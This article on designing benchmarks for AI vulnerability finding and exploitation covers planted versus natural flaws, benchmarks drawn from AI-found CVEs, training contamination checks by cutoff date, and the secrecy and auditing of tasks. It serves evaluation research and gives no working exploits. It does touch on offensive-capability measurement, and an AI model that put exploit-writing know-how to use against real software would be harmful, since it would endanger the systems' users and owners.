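Planting flaws lets benchmark builders choose which types to test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made *CWE-bench*'s 250 tasks by planting new flaws in real open-source projects that each had an earlier CVE. For each task, they wrote exploits for the planted flaws and tests of the program's normal functions. They accepted a task only if the flawed code failed these checks and a reference patch passed. The published fix for the old CVE also had to fail, so that a model couldn't pass by recalling it.

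The agent receives the code and a description of the likely attackers, but not the type, location or number of flaws. It has an hour and no internet access. The benchmark includes 29 tasks on access control and 23 on authentication and sessions.

The flaws are not trivial. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, succeeded in 67% of its attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. All 11 agents failed every attempt at 20 of the tasks.

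The 250 tasks cover 185 weakness types, so an obscure type counts almost as much as cross-site scripting. The overall score therefore measures performance on a mix of flaws that real software is unlikely to have.

### Are planted flaws easier?

Planted flaws can be as easy or as hard as the builder wants. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 in which AI systems searched real C and Java projects. Most of the final's 63 scored flaws were handmade to avoid contamination. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later tested ordinary fuzzers on all 63, and they found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger so that they could test how well the systems repaired flaws and recognised duplicates.

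Studies that directly compare planted flaws with natural ones disagree. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on repairing 15 real Java flaws and 41 planted variants of them. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the real flaws (53%) but only 10 of the planted ones (24%).

This is weak evidence that planted flaws are harder in general. Two of the real flaws supplied 17 of the 41 variants, and no model repaired any of those 17. Without them, the share of planted flaws repaired is 10 of 24, or 42%. The models may also have seen the fixes for the real flaws in training. The way the variants were made may also have made them harder to repair. A model altered the corrected code so that the security check no longer worked, and a check that looks right but does nothing may be harder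 to notice than a missing one.

Models seem to do better on artificial programs than on real code. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites research in which their accuracy was 10.5% higher on average on artificial datasets, such as Juliet. Juliet's file names reveal the type of flaw, so a model can sometimes answer without reading the code. This problem comes more from the dataset than from planting flaws, and it doesn't apply to a flaw carefully hidden in a real project.

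*CWE-bench* avoids such obvious clues, but planting flaws can leave subtler ones. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark whose flaws were inserted by a language model, warns that sudden changes in coding style might give them away. A builder can test for this by showing a model the edited function among untouched ones and asking which one somebody changed. If the model picks the edited function much more often than chance would predict, without mentioning any security problem, the edit is too visible.

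*Beyond Single Bugs* also assumes that the original code had no flaws. If a model finds a flaw that was already there, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. A benchmark builder who scores false alarms should have people check at least a sample of them.

### Testing models on flaws that AI found

*HoF-Bench* takes its 95 flaws from the 287 CVEs credited to the AI systems of AISLE, the start-up that built the benchmark. AISLE chose eight projects in which it had found at least five flaws that it could confirm in a single old version. Four are C projects, including OpenSSL and curl, and four are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

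These flaws fill a gap in the public records. Many had survived years of human review, fuzzing and commercial scanning. They include SQL injection, cross-site scripting and access-control flaws as well as memory errors.

The benchmark gives the model between one and seven files, including the one with the flaw, so it doesn't test whether a model can find the relevant files itself. Ten small, inexpensive models attempted each task four times. GPT-5.6 luna, the best of them, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in at least one of its four runs. Together, the ten models found 85.

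The selection is circular because a flaw can enter the benchmark only if an AI system has already found it. Suppose a program has 200 flaws and one company's AI has found 80 of them. A second model can find 70% of those 80 but only 10% of the other 120. It would score 70% on a test made from the AI-found flaws, although it can find only 68 of the 200, or 34%. The error is likely to be largest if the second model resembles the first, because the two will tend to miss the same flaws.

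*HoF-Bench* is therefore better for comparing inexpensive scanners than for estimating how many flaws a model would find in new code. Its CVEs are also public, so its builders can't rule out contamination. As AI finds a growing share of new flaws, tests made from ordinary CVE records will have the same bias to a lesser degree. Recording who or what found each flaw lets a builder check whether the score depends on the finder.

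The results also show that flaw type alone can be too broad a stratum. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each authorisation or authentication flaw in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. A builder who fills an access-control stratum entirely with JavaScript tasks could badly overestimate how well a model would do on C code. But the results cover only eight projects, so the differences may be partly due to the projects rather than the languages.

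### Other public records

GitHub advisories can add missing web flaws, while OSS-Fuzz can add missing memory errors. China's vulnerability database could add flaws in Chinese web software, but an evaluation's builder would often have to find the software and reconstruct the flaw without a reference link.

Building tasks from these sources loses entries in the same ways as building them from CVE records. For *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched OSV, a database of open-source advisories, for recent web flaws of seven types. They started with 744 entries. Excluding projects larger than 30 megabytes left 224, and checking that each flaw affected a web application and had accessible source code left 80. They then manually built a working environment for each flaw and wrote an exploit if the report had none.

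The size limit, which is unrelated to security, removed 70% of the entries. Results on the remaining 80 flaws are weak evidence of how well a model would do on large web applications. A builder using an advisory database to fill a gap should spend some of the budget on a few large projects, even though each takes longer to set up.

### Fresh flaws and contamination

Contamination happens in training, but an agent can also look up the answer during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies these problems, notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation treats the two separately. Cutting off internet access, as *CWE-bench* does, stops an agent from looking up answers online but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *Benchmark Contamination* also cites research in which contamination raised the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model about 2.5 times as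 much as those of a 1-billion-parameter model, so contamination can change rankings as well as inflate scores.

Builders usually look for training contamination by comparing flaws that became public before a model's training cutoff with those that became public afterwards. *CyberGym* did this for four models in 2025:

| Model | Solved before the cutoff | Solved after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
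| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the groups of newer flaws are so small that a large effect could have gone unnoticed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval runs from a score about 8 points higher on the newer flaws to one about 6 points higher on the older flaws. Contamination could therefore account for half of the model's 11.9% score without showing up in this comparison.

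The 2025 result is also weak evidence about current models, which solve most of *CyberGym*'s tasks and may be better at using what they remember. Newer comparisons are inconclusive. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, found no consistent advantage on flaws from before the cutoff. However, it grouped undisclosed flaws and flaws without a CVE with those from after the cutoff, so the two groups differ in more than date. Ullah and colleagues cite a study in which models sometimes did better on flaws published after their cutoff. Memory can't explain that, and Ullah and colleagues point to changes in the records.

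### When the mix changes with the date

The kinds of flaws published in 2026 differ from those published earlier, partly because AI tools and new reporters are finding different ones. Comparing a model's scores on older and newer flaws therefore mixes the effect of memorization with the effect of this change.

Suppose memory errors make up 10% of the tasks from before a model's cutoff and 20% of those from after it. The hypothetical model from earlier solves 80% of memory errors and 30% of other flaws. With no contamination, it would score 35% on the older tasks and 40% on the newer ones. If training on the older flaws raised its score on them by five points, it would score 40% on both sets. The builder would see no difference and might wrongly conclude there was no contamination.

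*JavaVulBench* (2026) automates the comparison for Java flaws. For each model, it labels CVEs from before the cutoff "risky" and later ones "clean", then reports a separate score for the clean group. However, splitting CVEs only by date doesn't correct for changes in the mix of flaws.

Such a split can leave little data. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), each test setting had 16 results from after the models' cutoffs, but they came from only three distinct CVEs. The paper does not calculate an overall comparison, because doing so would have counted the same flaws repeatedly and mixed the effect of recency with those of platform and difficulty.

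A builder can reduce the problem by comparing flaws of the same type and language, or by weighting both groups to the same mix of types and languages. An older model, trained before any of the flaws became public, is also a useful control. Suppose a new model scores 60% on flaws from before its cutoff and 50% on later ones, while the older model scores 30% and 25%. The older model could not have seen either group, so its five-point drop suggests that the later flaws are harder. The new model drops ten points, and the extra five are a rough estimate of contamination. This estimate assumes that harder flaws lower both models' scores by the same number of points.

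Another approach is to disguise the same flaws, which keeps the mix of flaws the same. *CheckerBench* (2026) asks agents to write static-analysis rules that detect flaws. On 100 tasks, it compared paraphrased versions with versions that also replaced identifiers, such as function names. Replacing the identifiers cut the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 recalled the exact CVE from 10% to 1%, but its success rate fell by only three percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, recall fell from 8% to 1% and success by two percentage points.

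Recognising a flaw therefore seems to help only a little with this kind of task. A model that can't name the CVE might still benefit from having seen the code. The result also may not hold for exploits, where a published example could help much more.

A comparison by date also needs the flaw's earliest public trace, which may be a silent fix, and the model's training cutoff, which some developers don't publish. Fresh tasks also soon become older than the latest models. In *CheckerBench*, only three of the 300 tasks had a CVE published after Claude Opus 4.8's release.

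### Searching current code

A builder can avoid old flaws by having a system look for new ones in current software. Korda and Evron ran their system, OpenAnt, on eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions in total. It first discarded the functions it classified as unreachable by outsiders, which left 2,281. Models then flagged 376 possible flaws, and 190 remained after a review in which a model tried to work out a realistic attack. Finally, a model wrote and ran an exploit for each of the 190, and 144 worked in its own test environment.

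The search cost $1,461, or about $10 per working exploit. Many of the findings involved missing permission checks or ways for users to give themselves extra privileges, and both kinds of flaw are scarce in executable benchmarks. But 147 of the 190 came from two projects, the automation tools Flowise and n8n.

Nobody knows how many flaws OpenAnt missed, so its success rate is unknown. It confirmed one working exploit in OpenSSL. From that count alone, we can't tell whether the version it searched had few flaws or OpenAnt is poor at finding flaws in complicated C code.

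Planting known flaws in the code before the search would give a rough estimate of how many flaws the system misses. If it found only 6 of 30 planted flaws, it probably missed many natural ones too, provided that the planted flaws were about as hard to find. Most challenges in DARPA's competition contained planted flaws, but eight had none and tested only whether the systems could discover new ones.

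Confirmed discoveries can become tasks for later models. Evaluators should label each task with the system that found the flaw, because these tasks have the same circularity as *HoF-Bench*.

### A test of 200 tasks

Suppose a builder has the budget for 200 tasks and wants a score for the earlier target of 30% memory errors, 40% injection flaws and 30% access-control flaws. Dividing the tasks in the same proportions gives 60, 80 and 60. One reasonable choice of sources is:

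| Source | Memory errors | Injection flaws | Access-control flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Recent CVEs and GitHub advisories | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Private flaws from partner companies | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Planted flaws | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 60 | 200 |

OSS-Fuzz could easily supply all 60 memory errors, but the score for the whole stratum would then depend on flaws found by fuzzing. Ten therefore come from CVE records of flaws that people found by other means. Most of the private flaws are access control flaws, because public tasks are scarcest there and company trackers seem to hold the most such flaws. They should come from several companies if possible, so that they don't all involve the same permission system.

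The table has no row for AI-found flaws because recent advisories already include many of them. The builder should record how each flaw was found and report the score with and without the AI-found ones.

With the earlier example model's solve rates (85%, 60% and 20%), the score's standard error would be about 3.0 points if the tasks were unrelated. For a 200-task test with the old 80/15/5 mix, it would be 5.3 points after reweighting.

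Every stratum contains both planted and natural flaws, so the builder can check whether the model solves both at similar rates. With 60 planted and 140 natural tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 15 points, so the check will reveal only a large gap. For example, if the model solved 40% of the planted access-control flaws but 15% of the natural ones, including the planted flaws would raise the stratum's solve rate from 15% to 23% and the overall score by 2.5 points. In that case, the builder should lead with the score on natural flaws.

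A builder who can't get private flaws could plant 50 more instead. But then 50 of the 60 access-control tasks would be artificial, leaving only ten natural ones for comparison. The builder would do better to spend more on reconstructing access-control flaws from public advisories, even if that means a smaller test.

The right sources also depend on who will use the score. An AI company worried about misuse should probably replace most of the private flaws with flaws that attackers have exploited in widely used products, because they are less likely to have the source code of a company's internal applications.

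### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping tasks secret reduces contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Ding and Wu could audit *CyberGym*'s tasks only because the benchmark is public. A secret benchmark with as many faults might produce misleading scores for years.

*CWE-bench* makes a sensible compromise by publishing 100 tasks and holding back 150. In the original runs, the 11 agents' scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average, which is a useful baseline for later models. If later models' scores rise sharply on the public tasks but barely change on the hidden ones, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

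In the 200-task example, the builder could publish the 90 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, CVEs and advisories, whose fixes are already public, along with 20 of the planted ones. The remaining 90 planted tasks would stay secret, but an independent auditor could examine them all under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults it found.

Heldt and colleagues could release less, because some of the flaws they used were still unpatched. They published anonymised results and the scripts that produce their tables, and invited other researchers to request controlled access to the environments. Readers can check the arithmetic from the public files, but they need access to the environments to judge whether a task was fair.

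A builder can make secret tasks easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one before any model attempts it, as Anthropic does for its unpublished findings. When a supplier later fixes a private flaw and agrees to disclosure, the builder can release the task, and anyone can confirm that it is the one the models attempted. The builder can then replace it with new secret tasks.

Even with these safeguards, testing a commercial model usually exposes the tasks to its developer, because the code and instructions go to that company. The builder needs a written agreement that the developer won't keep the tasks or use them in training, but outsiders have little way of checking that the developer complies.
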